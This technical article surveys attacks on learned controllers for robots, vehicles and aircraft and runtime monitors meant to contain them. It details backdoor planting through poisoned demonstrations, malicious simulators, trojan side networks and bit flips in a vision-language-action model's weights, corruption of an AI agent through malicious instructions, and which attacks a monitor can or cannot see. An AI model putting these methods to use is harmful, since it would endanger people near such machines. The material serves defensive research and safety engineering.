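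Adversarial behaviour learned against one controller can also work against others. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), simulated traffic was trained to provoke one driving planner and then tested on others without retraining. The paper's score, based on attributing responsibility for events, was 87.8% with a simplified version of the original planner and 86.0% with one of a different design. At most 0.04% of the behaviour was infeasible. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three kinds of driving policy against adversarial traffic and found that a partly learned one performed well at low speed but was brittle at high speed. Both papers developed their traffic as a testing tool. A real attacker would need to control other vehicles, which is much harder than printing a patch.

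### How a backdoor enters a controller

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger, such as an object in view or a particular position. The attacker plants it before the machine goes into service, and afterwards needs only to present the trigger or wait for it to occur.

An attacker can poison the demonstrations that an imitating network learns from, even without altering the expert's commands. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a red square of 3 by 3 pixels to some of the images for which the correct command was to accelerate, so the network learned to associate the square with accelerating. Altering 2.31% of the dataset was enough to make the network accelerate almost every time the square appeared, while its normal performance stayed close to that of an untouched policy. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm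 Manipulation* (2026) needed five altered recordings, a tenth of the training set. Its arms succeeded in up to ten out of ten normal trials and dropped an item in up to ten out of ten trials when the trigger, an ordinary workshop object, was present.

Reinforcement learning relies on a simulator rather than demonstrations, and the simulator often comes from someone else. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. When the trigger appears during training and the network does not choose the attacker's command, the simulator executes random commands for a while. Random behaviour earns little reward in almost any task, so the network learns that giving the attacker's command brings more reward. Rathbun and colleagues used this method to train a small wheeled robot to cross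 an intersection. The real robot avoided another robot in its path, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present.

Their definitions also explain why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. Let V(s) be a policy's expected total future reward from state s. The attacker wants the poisoned policy to have nearly the same V as a clean one in all ordinary states, but to output the attacker's command in triggered states. Conventional testing estimates V in ordinary states, where the attacker has made the two policies perform almost equally well. In this formal model, no triggered state is an ordinary state, so more ordinary tests do not help detect the backdoor.

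Physical triggers are less dependable than these results suggest. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), two earlier methods set off the hidden behaviour on a real robot in only 34.5% and 57.0% of trials. Changes in the camera image and sensor readings outside the attacker's control interfered with their triggers. The paper's own method did better, and when the trigger was absent, its robot still reached the goal without a collision in 89.1% of trials.

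### A trojan beside the main network

An attacker who can alter the finished software doesn't need to alter the training data. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) simulated a two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. They first trained a network on about 100,000 recorded steps to imitate a conventional controller. The network takes the robot's position, heading and destination and outputs a speed for each wheel.

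They then added a second network, the trojan, which receives the same inputs and returns a number m. The software multiplies both wheel speeds by m before sending them to the wheels. The trojan learned to return 1 almost everywhere, which leaves the speeds unchanged, and a different value inside a 20 by 20 centimetre square at the charging station. It has about 4,600 weights, compared with 100,000 in the main network, and adding it does not change the main network's weights. An attacker could write the same rule as a line of ordinary code, but an auditor would find that more easily.

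In one version, m falls to 0 and the robot stops short of its charger, which looks like a routine fault. In the other, m rises to 10 and the robot suddenly speeds up. Younesi and colleagues measured how far m differed from 1, as a fraction of the full range in the training data. Inside the square, the average was 0.90 for the stopping version and 0.93 for the accelerating one. Outside the square, the averages were 0.01 and 0.03.

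If the range runs from 1 to 10, an average of 0.03 means that wheel speeds outside the square were off by about 30%, which is less favorable to the attacker than the figure suggests. The multiplier reportedly stayed close to 1 for most of the journey, so the larger deviations probably came near the edge of the square. The simulation also covered only the geometry of the robot's motion, and real motors might not reach ten times the commanded speed.

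The chance that a test will find such a trojan depends on the trigger. The trigger zone covers 1/400 of a floor 4 metres square, so random placements of the robot would soon find it, and a single test of the charging routine would be enough. Younesi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also require a particular heading and destination. If the heading had to fall within a 5-degree range and the destination within another 20-centimetre square, only about one random test in 11.5 million would meet all three conditions.

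The trojan changes the wheel speeds inside the controller, so a runtime assurance monitor placed after the controller receives the altered speeds along with the robot's true position. The monitor can reject a dangerous speed without detecting the trojan. However, a robot that stops before reaching its charger may never leave the safe set, in which case the monitor does not intervene.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

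Attackers can also plant a backdoor after the network is deployed, by flipping individual bits of its stored weights. On some hardware, repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells can flip bits, a technique known as Rowhammer. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole model and can flip chosen bits, but cannot retrain the model or touch its training data.

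This attack exploits the network's existing ability to recognise many objects. Flipping sixty bits makes one internal signal respond to the trigger object, and flipping eight more strengthens that signal's influence on the robot's movements. One target was a variant of OpenVLA, whose weights hold roughly 110 billion bits. In simulated tasks on two robot models, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger object, the task completion rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

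The robot completed none of its tasks when the trigger was a red mug. Green, blue and yellow mugs had little effect, but an orange mug in one orientation cut the success rate to about 65%. A tester who tried many objects might therefore notice something odd without finding the exact trigger. Comparing the model file with the approved version would miss flips made later in working memory, so the system would have to repeat the comparison during operation. Zhao and colleagues measured failure as uncompleted tasks and did not steer the robot towards any particular kind of harm.

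### Poisoned recordings of the plant

Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to false data if engineers design them directly from recordings of the plant. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who alters only the recorded states can ensure that every controller that appears stable on the recordings is unstable on the real plant. The result covers linear plants with linear controllers, not neural networks.

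The scalar plant x′ = 1.1x + u shows why. Suppose the attacker alters the recordings so that the plant appears to follow

x′ = 3.1x + u.

The designer chooses a controller u = −kx. The apparent plant is stable only if the multiplier 3.1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be between 2.1 and 4.1. On the real plant, the multiplier is 1.1 − k, which then lies between −3 and −1, so every deviation grows. With k = 3.1, the deviation doubles and changes sign at each step.

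For a plant with several state variables, the eigenvalues of the closed loop replace the multiplier, and the loop is stable if they are all smaller than 1 in magnitude. The attack shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount δ. If the designer has made all the apparent eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude, the real ones must be larger than |δ| − 1, so a shift of 2 or more makes them all larger than 1. The attacker does not need a model of the plant or knowledge of the design method. Digge and colleagues also show how to produce false recordings that are consistent from one step to the next, which makes them harder to detect.

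Unlike a backdoored controller, this one fails as soon as it runs, so a cautious trial on the real plant would expose the attack. An engineer who first fitted an explicit model to the data might also notice that the plant should not behave as the model predicts. Digge and colleagues point out that designing the controller directly from data removes this opportunity. Runtime assurance is vulnerable too if its fallback controller was designed from the same recordings, because the fallback would be unstable.

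### False gains from an AI agent

Some newer systems keep a conventional controller but let an AI agent adjust it during operation. The agent may supply feedback gains, the numbers that set how strongly the controller responds to each deviation, such as the 0.6 in u = −0.6x. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) examines an attacker who falsifies these gains, either by intercepting them on their way to the controller or by corrupting the agent, for example through malicious instructions in text it reads.

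They assume that both the agent and the controller reject any gains that would make the loop unstable. This check is not enough, because stability only means that deviations die out eventually. Take two quantities p and q that change at each step according to

p′ = 0.9p + 10q and q′ = 0.9q.

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the loop is stable. But if p starts at 0 and q at 1, p rises to 10, 18 and 24 in the first three steps and peaks at almost 39 after nine or ten. After 50 steps it is back below 3. If the safe set requires p to stay under 20, the plant leaves it on the third step.

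Eslami and Yu searched 1,000 random changes to the controller gains in a linear model of a vehicle's sideways, turning and rolling motion, and kept the most damaging one that passed the stability check. The largest eigenvalue rose only from 0.854 to 0.908, but the worst-case growth of a deviation (its largest later size divided by its initial size) rose almost 80-fold, from 3.07 to 244.3, with the peak after one second. This measure combines speeds, angles and distances, so it doesn't convert directly into metres off course. A real steering system would also reach its physical limits well before the peak the linear model predicts. Still, the result shows that a stability check does little to limit how large a temporary deviation can become.

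In a slower version, the attacker changed the gains slightly every second. Each update passed the check until the loop became unstable after 138 seconds.

Many conventional attack detectors compare each sensor reading with the value a plant model predicts from the commands. They miss false gains because the plant and the model receive the same command, so the prediction stays accurate however far the plant swings. Authenticating the messages stops interception, but a corrupted agent sends its false gains as authentic messages. Eslami and Yu propose checking predicted transient growth as well as stability, but they describe the proposal as preliminary. A runtime assurance monitor that checks the state and every command has a better chance against false gains than a conventional detector, provided its fallback controller does not take its gains from the same agent.

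### What the monitor can still see and stop

The table below assumes that the monitor sits between the controller and the actuators, on hardware the attacker hasn't compromised. Observation attacks have more than one row because some deceive only the controller, while others can also deceive the monitor. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker changes only what the policy receives, so a monitor with its own sensor connection would still get true readings. A false satellite signal also deceives a monitor that relies on satellite positioning. An attacker may combine attacks from several rows, as Shi and colleagues did, and the worst of their entries in each column then applies.

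| Attack | What the attacker falsifies | Do the monitor's own data stay true? | Can the attacker act after the monitor's check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings sent only to the policy | The policy's input | Yes | No |
| False signals to a shared sensor, such as satellite positioning or lidar | The measurement | No | No |
| Printed patch or altered scene | The network's interpretation of the image | Yes, unless the monitor relies on the same camera | No |
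| Command overwritten before the check | The command | Yes | No |
| Command overwritten after the check, or a compromised actuator | The command or its execution | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes and other physical disturbances | Nothing | Yes | Yes, by moving the plant |
| Provocation by other agents | Nothing | Yes | Yes, by changing the surroundings |
| Poisoned demonstrations or a malicious simulator | The policy's training | Yes | No |
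| Trojan network inside the controller | The controller's software | Yes | No |
| Flipped bits in the policy's weights | The stored policy | Yes | No |
| Poisoned recordings of the plant | The data behind the controller's design | Live readings do, but a plant model fitted to the recordings is false | No |
| False gains from an AI agent | The controller's parameters | Yes | No, if the monitor checks every command |

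## How a monitor and a fallback controller keep the plant safe

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design that places a monitor between the controller and the actuators. Engineers devised it in the 1990s to test complex new controllers on machines that had to stay safe during the test. Researchers still use it, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as the runtime layer for machines that contain large general-purpose networks.

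Simplex combines an untrusted controller (here the learned policy), a fallback controller and a monitor. The fallback controller may do the task slowly or not at all, as long as it is simple enough for engineers to analyse. In every control period, the monitor checks the state and the proposed command, then selects which controller's command goes to the actuators.

A neural network can share a computer with the monitor and fallback controller if it is isolated from them. Nesti and colleagues ran their networks under Linux in one virtual machine and put the monitor, fallback controller, sensing and actuation in another. A hypervisor, a small supervising program, isolated the two machines so that malicious code on the Linux side could not reach the monitor. This arrangement also handles late network outputs, because the monitor can use the fallback controller's command when the deadline passes.

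### States that are safe but already lost

The recoverable set is the largest set of states with two properties: every state in it is safe, and the fallback controller never lets the plant leave it. For the vehicle, whose fallback is full braking at 8 m/s², it contains the states in which

gap > v²/16.

At 20 m/s that means a gap of more than 25 metres.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller as well as on the plant. If the vehicle's fallback controller braked at only 4 m/s² for passenger comfort, it would need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A gap of 40 metres would then be unrecoverable, although full braking could easily stop the vehicle in time.

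Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol per litre. The device cannot remove insulin once it has been delivered, so the most its fallback controller can do is switch off the pump. Just after an excessive dose, the patient's glucose may still be normal even though it will fall below 4 whatever the device does. Phan and colleagues therefore call a state recoverable if glucose never drops below 4 with the pump off. This definition covers only low glucose, since switching off the pump does not help a patient whose glucose is too high.

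### The switching condition

A monitor that waited for the plant to leave the recoverable set would always act too late, so it has to look one control period ahead. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the switching condition as follows. Control passes to the fallback controller if the proposed command could

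1. take the plant through an unsafe state at any moment during the next period, or
2. leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period.

"Could" covers every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as wind up to a stated strength. The first test is needed because a plant can enter an unsafe state between two checks. A drone that moves a metre between checks might hit a thin cable, even though its state looks safe at both checks.

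Under this condition, a plant that starts in a recoverable state always stays safe. The proof is by induction over control periods. Suppose the plant is in a recoverable state at the start of a period. If the monitor accepts the proposed command, the command has passed both tests, so the plant stays safe during the period and ends it in a recoverable state. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over and, by the definition of the recoverable set, keeps the plant safe during the period and inside the set at the end. In both cases, the next period also starts in a recoverable state.

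Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set, but they can use a smaller set that they are sure about, as long as the fallback never lets the plant leave it. The monitor will then switch more often than it has to, but the proof still works.

### The vehicle, one period at a time

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the learned policy proposes full acceleration. During the next 0.1 s the vehicle would cover

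20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres

and reach 20.3 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.3²/16, or 25.76 metres. The two distances add up to 27.77 metres, so the monitor must switch to the fallback if the gap is no larger than that.

If the gap is 28 metres, the monitor accepts the command, and one period later the vehicle is 25.985 metres from the obstacle at 20.3 m/s. If the policy then proposes full acceleration again, the vehicle would need 28.57 metres to stop, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The fallback brakes, and the vehicle stops 23 centimetres short of the obstacle.

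The threshold depends on what the policy proposes. If the policy proposes holding speed, the threshold is a gap of 27 metres. If it proposes full braking, the threshold is 25 metres, which is the boundary of the recoverable set, because the fallback would do the same.

A longer control period makes the monitor require more distance before it allows full acceleration. That threshold would rise to 39.3 metres if the vehicle checked its commands every 0.5 s, and fall to 25.3 metres if it checked them every 0.01 s.

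Phan and colleagues used the same braking formula for a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it at 1.6 m/s². The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. They added 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for any part of an obstacle that might stick out between two neighbouring sensors' lines of sight. A state at top speed is therefore recoverable only if the shortest sensor reading is at least 0.41 metres.

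### Barrier certificates

For the vehicle, a single formula describes the recoverable set exactly. For most plants nobody can write such a formula down. Engineers can instead look for a barrier certificate, a barrier function h that marks out a smaller set known to lie inside the recoverable one. It must be negative in every unsafe state, and whenever the fallback controller is in charge it must satisfy

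dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A plant that starts with h above zero therefore stays there under the fallback controller, which makes every state with h > 0 recoverable. (Damare and colleagues' printed definition also requires h to be zero or positive in every safe state. Taken literally that would erase the difference between safe and recoverable states, and their method doesn't need it.)

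A suitable function for the vehicle is

h = gap − v²/16,

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking h stays constant, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. If the vehicle accelerates at a instead, h falls at a rate of v(1 + a/8), which is 27.5 metres per second at 20 m/s and full acceleration.

The monitor needs to know what h will be one period from now. Damare and colleagues estimate it with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value and its rates of change. If T is the control period and h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th time derivative of h under the proposed command, the estimate is

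ĥ = h + h⁽¹⁾T + h⁽²⁾T²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾Tⁿ/n!

and its error is at most

λ = (largest possible |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|) × Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

The monitor switches to the fallback controller if ĥ − λ is zero or less. The bound λ is valid only while the state variables stay within ranges the designer has fixed, so the monitor also switches if any variable could leave its range during the period.

For the vehicle with n = 1, the first derivative is −27.5, so the expansion predicts that h will fall by 2.75 metres in 0.1 s. The second derivative is −4.125, which gives an error bound of 4.125 × 0.01/2, or about 0.02 metres. The monitor must therefore switch when h is 2.77 metres or less. At 20 m/s, h is the gap minus 25 metres, so the monitor must switch at a gap of 27.77 metres, as before. Without the error bound, it would switch at 27.75 metres, which is two centimetres too late.

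The published test checks ĥ − λ only at the end of the control period, but the switching condition covers the whole period. In principle, h could fall below zero and recover before the test checks it. Checking the lowest value of ĥ − λ over the period would detect this. The difference is probably small at the 3.2-millisecond control period Damare and colleagues used.

The plant in this study was a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators, and the learned policy regulated the voltage of a solar inverter. An optimisation method produced the barrier functions by starting from a small set around the operating point and expanding it step by step. The resulting polynomials had 41 to 92 terms, depending on which generators were connected. A computer can evaluate such a polynomial much faster than it can calculate all the states the plant might reach. A neural network can also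 be trained to serve as the barrier function, but someone then has to verify that network.

Damare and colleagues tested how early the monitor would switch to the fallback controller by replacing the policy with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The reference was 0.48 kV and the safety limit 0.4944 kV. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. A monitor that switches this late restricts the policy very little, though the test covered only one kind of bad behaviour in one configuration.

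### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stayed disabled until somebody switched it on again. That rule suits testing a new controller, but it would keep a learned policy disabled for the rest of its mission after an occasional mistake or a one-second attack.

Returning control to the policy as soon as the switching condition no longer holds would be safe, but it would make the vehicle that stopped 23 centimetres short approach the obstacle in jerks. As the vehicle slows down, one period of acceleration adds less and less to the distance it needs to stop. At about 1 m/s, with 30 centimetres to go, the monitor could allow full acceleration again. The policy would accelerate for a tenth of a second, the fallback would brake, and the cycle would repeat. If the monitor returned control only when the policy could accelerate for five periods without triggering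 another switch, the vehicle would stop without jerking.

Phan and colleagues propose two stricter rules of this kind. One simulates the learned policy and the plant together for some time ahead and returns control to the policy if no switch to the fallback would occur. The other, which their rover used, returns control when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. The rover's fallback brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, then turns and drives that way. The monitor returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Neither rule affects the safety proof, because the switching condition applies again as soon as the policy regains control. But the choice of rule does affect how much of the time the policy is in control. In one microgrid configuration, requiring the simulation to show no switch for four periods rather than two lengthened the fallback's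 average time in control from 7 periods to 16.

If the policy regains control unchanged, it may soon repeat its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture therefore retrains the policy while the fallback controller controls the plant. The policy keeps proposing commands, but they go to a simulation that predicts their effects instead of to the actuators. A command that would have triggered the switching condition gets a large penalty, and any other command gets the usual reward.

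The rover drove from 10,000 random starting points, and the monitor intervened in 456 of those runs, which provided about 71,000 updates for retraining the policy. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without its fallback on 1,000 starts. Retraining cut the number of runs that triggered the switching condition from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training with three million more samples helped less, presumably because most of those samples came from situations the policy could already handle. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test provides little evidence of how well the improvement would carry over to a new site.

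The penalty was essential. In an experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues also trained policies without it, replacing every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and letting the policy learn from the replacement. When they removed the fallback, these policies proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the policies trained with penalties never did. Replacing bad commands during training may prevent a network from learning which of its commands were bad.

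Retraining the policy while it is in service gives an attacker another chance to influence what it learns. The monitor still checks every command the retrained policy issues, so such an attack should reduce performance rather than safety.

### Checking the plan instead of the fallback controller

The proof requires a fallback controller that provably keeps the plant safe starting from any state in a known set. For a fast nonlinear plant such as an aircraft, designing one can be harder than training the policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its design tolerates errors in the fallback controller because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it.

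At each step, the policy proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds a sequence of commands that should then bring the plant to safety. The monitor simulates this plan, using reachability analysis to cover every possible outcome if the plant is subject to disturbances. It accepts the plan only if the plant stays safe throughout and ends in a condition that can last indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside or a drone on the ground. It then executes the policy's command and stores the rest of the plan. If the monitor rejects the next plan, or cannot finish checking it in time, it executes the next stored command.

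For the vehicle, a plan might consist of 0.1 s of acceleration followed by 2.54 s of full braking. If the next plan fails its check, the vehicle brakes as the stored plan specifies. The safety proof is again by induction. The monitor starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy stays in control throughout if its commands are all recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. In practice the last two conditions hold only approximately, so the policy sometimes loses control unnecessarily, but the vehicle remains safe.

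Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other from evenly spaced points on a circle. The untrusted controller sent each aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The fallback planner was untrustworthy too. It consisted of neural networks that compressed the decision table of an unmanned-aircraft collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone guided three aircraft, two came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart.

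The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but were overcautious, with a closest approach of 5,342 feet. Under Black-Box Simplex the closest approach fell to 1,600 feet, and the aircraft flew much closer to the untrusted controller's straight-line paths. With 15 aircraft the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft ended up circling the centre, although nobody had programmed them to.

These results come from a deterministic simulation in which the monitor's model and the plant were the same, so they test the monitor's logic but not the accuracy of its model. Computing time is also a limitation. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft on a laptop. Checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft on one processor would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controllers issued a new decision every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe by following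 their stored plans in the meantime, but the policy would seldom be in control. The method was faster for simpler machines. Reachability analysis for seven ground robots with uncertain positions and speeds took about 1.5 milliseconds.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

Switching to the fallback is a drastic answer to a command that is only slightly wrong. A safety filter changes the command by as little as possible. If u* is the learned policy's command, the most common kind, the barrier filter, looks for the command u that

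minimises ‖u − u*‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under u, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. This is the barrier certificate's condition with σ(h) = αh, applied now to whatever command the filter lets through and not only to the fallback's.

The vehicle has only one command, its acceleration, so the condition reduces to an upper limit:

u ≤ 8(αh/v − 1).

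With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows full acceleration until the gap shrinks to 52.5 metres. It allows no acceleration at 45 metres, and it requires braking at 4 m/s² at 35 metres and full braking at 25 metres. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α = 10, it first intervenes at 27.75 metres, the switching point that the Taylor expansion gave without its error bound. The barrier condition assumes continuous correction, so a filter that acts only every 0.1 s needs a small extra margin.

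The barrier function h must account for what the actuators can do. The function gap − v²/16 does, because full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or positive. If h were the gap alone, the condition would become v ≤ α × gap, because the gap shrinks at speed v whatever the current acceleration. At 20 m/s and α = 1, no command could then satisfy the condition at any gap below 20 metres.

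Another kind of filter doesn't depend on a designer's guess at h. It uses reachability analysis to calculate a value function V(x), the smallest safety margin the plant will ever have from state x onwards if the best possible commands meet the worst allowed disturbances. With m(x) as the present safety margin and x′ as the next state, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }

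where u ranges over the commands and w over the disturbances. A computer can start with V = m and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the vehicle the best strategy is to brake fully, and V comes out as gap − v²/16 again. The filter lets the learned policy's command through if V stays positive after it in the worst case. Otherwise it issues the command that gives the highest V.

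Since V takes every possible strategy into account, the states where it is positive form the largest recoverable set that any fallback controller could have. But the number of grid points needed to compute V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the vehicle's two variables require 10,000 grid points, while the F-16 model's 16 variables would require 10³². Engineers therefore can't use the method on a plant of that size unless they can split the plant into parts or approximate V.

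In each period, a predictive filter calculates a whole trajectory by searching for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learned policy's command, keeps the plant safe and ends in a set where a known controller can hold it. Mehmood and colleagues describe earlier work on vehicles that used predictive control in this way, with the rest of each trajectory serving as the backup if the next calculation fails. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 27.5 metres, and the policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². A Simplex monitor would brake at 8 m/s². A predictive filter would instead reduce the acceleration to 1.95 m/s², which still leaves just enough room to stop.

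For systems with a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot that moves between the cells of a grid, the equivalent is called a shield. A program starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are no more to delete. In each state that remains, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state. For example, a vehicle might be moving at three cells per step, with an obstacle five cells ahead, and be able to change its speed by at most one cell per step at a time. If it kept its speed, it would be two cells away after this step and would hit the obstacle on the next, even if it slowed down then. The shield therefore permits only slowing down now. Phan and colleagues point out that a plant with continuous states first needs a finite approximation, and the guarantee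 then depends on how accurate the approximation is.

### Switching or filtering

The mechanisms differ mainly in how much work the designer does beforehand and how much the computer has to do in each control period.

| Mechanism | What the designer prepares | What the computer does in each period | What replaces a rejected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a barrier certificate | A proven fallback controller, a barrier function and an error bound | Evaluates a polynomial | The fallback's command |
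| Black-Box Simplex | A plant model and a test for safe endings | Simulates a whole plan, or computes its reachable states | The next command of the stored plan |
| Barrier filter | A barrier function that respects the actuators' limits | Solves a small optimisation problem | The nearest command that meets the barrier condition |
| Reachability filter | The value function over the whole state space | Looks up V for the states that could follow | The command with the highest V |
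| Predictive filter | A plant model and a safe set in which to end | Optimises a whole trajectory | The nearest command from which a safe plan exists |
| Shield | The permitted actions in a finite model | Looks up a table | A permitted action |

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a barrier filter's optimisation problem has a simple quadratic form only if the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise the problem is harder, and the designer can no longer be sure that the computer will solve it within the control period. Conflicting safety requirements or actuator limits may also leave it without a solution. Reachability analysis during operation has similar trouble meeting deadlines. It also tends to overestimate the set of possible states, because the computer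 encloses this curved set in a simpler shape at every step, and the excess accumulates until the monitor raises false alarms.

A Simplex monitor is less conservative when the designer can prove that more of the plant's states are recoverable. For a nonlinear plant, designers often approximate the recoverable set with an ellipsoid around the operating point, which is quick to check but may leave out much of the true set. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by certifying several fallback controllers and having the monitor select one to suit the situation. On a mobile robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A filter's conservatism similarly depends on its barrier function, but a filter can leave the learned policy with partial control where Simplex would switch to the fallback.

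Filters are prone to chattering, a rapid alternation between commands that wears out actuators. Near the edge of the permitted set, tiny fluctuations in the state can switch the correction on and off in successive periods. Simplex can avoid this with a strict rule for returning control. Jäger and colleagues cite chattering in favor of their own Simplex design, but this argument is weaker against a filter with a small α, which starts to correct early and gently. That filter gives up some performance for smoother commands.

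Mixing the two controllers' commands in gradually changing proportions would avoid abrupt switches, but the mixture can be unsafe even when both commands are safe. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average command leads straight into it.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented system of this kind in service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), treats the human pilot as the untrusted controller. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an official Air Force account, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up in a 5-G climb and then hands control back.

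Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, could only call to him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The system's requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The Simplex proof instead puts safety first, as an absolute condition, and allows the policy whatever freedom remains. The Air Force's ranking makes sense for pilots who fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept taking over. It also means the system must intervene as late as possible, when the manoeuvre will only just succeed.

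In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the system probably fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries. That is good evidence for a last resort, but it falls far short of the standard of one failure in a billion flight hours. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it, has credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest of them in July 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive who gave higher figures of at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts leave out emergencies in which the system acted too late or not at all.

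The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy plans to install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler. The system's record shows that a monitor and a simple recovery manoeuvre can work on a fast aircraft under real conditions. But a disoriented or unconscious pilot is not trying to defeat the monitor, so the saves don't show whether the system would withstand an opponent who falsifies the satellite position used to predict the aircraft's path.

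## Why the guarantee need not depend on the learned policy

In the Simplex proof, all that matters in each control period is whether the proposed command passes the monitor's test, not who proposed it or why. A monitor that catches a policy's accidental errors should therefore also block unsafe commands from an attacker who has taken over the policy.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) states the result for every policy and every certified starting state. For the result to hold, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) sets conditions only on the starting state, the monitor and the fallback controller, not on the policy.

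### The argument in four premises

For a real machine, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Every command that reaches the actuators has either passed the monitor or come from the fallback controller.
2. The monitor's estimate of the plant's state is accurate enough for the switching condition to work.
3. The monitor's model of the plant is correct, and the fallback controller works from every state in which a switch can occur.
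4. The safe set excludes all the harms that matter.

If all four premises are true and the plant starts in a recoverable state, no policy can cause any of those harms, even one an attacker fully controls. Premises 1 to 3 let the Simplex induction run from one period to the next, so the plant never leaves the safe set. Premise 4 ensures that staying in the safe set is enough to prevent those harms.

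Unlike adversarial training and offline proofs, which work on the network itself, this kind of guarantee lets engineers retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. They instead have to examine the monitor, the fallback controller, the sensors and the wiring, which are far easier to analyse than seven billion weights.

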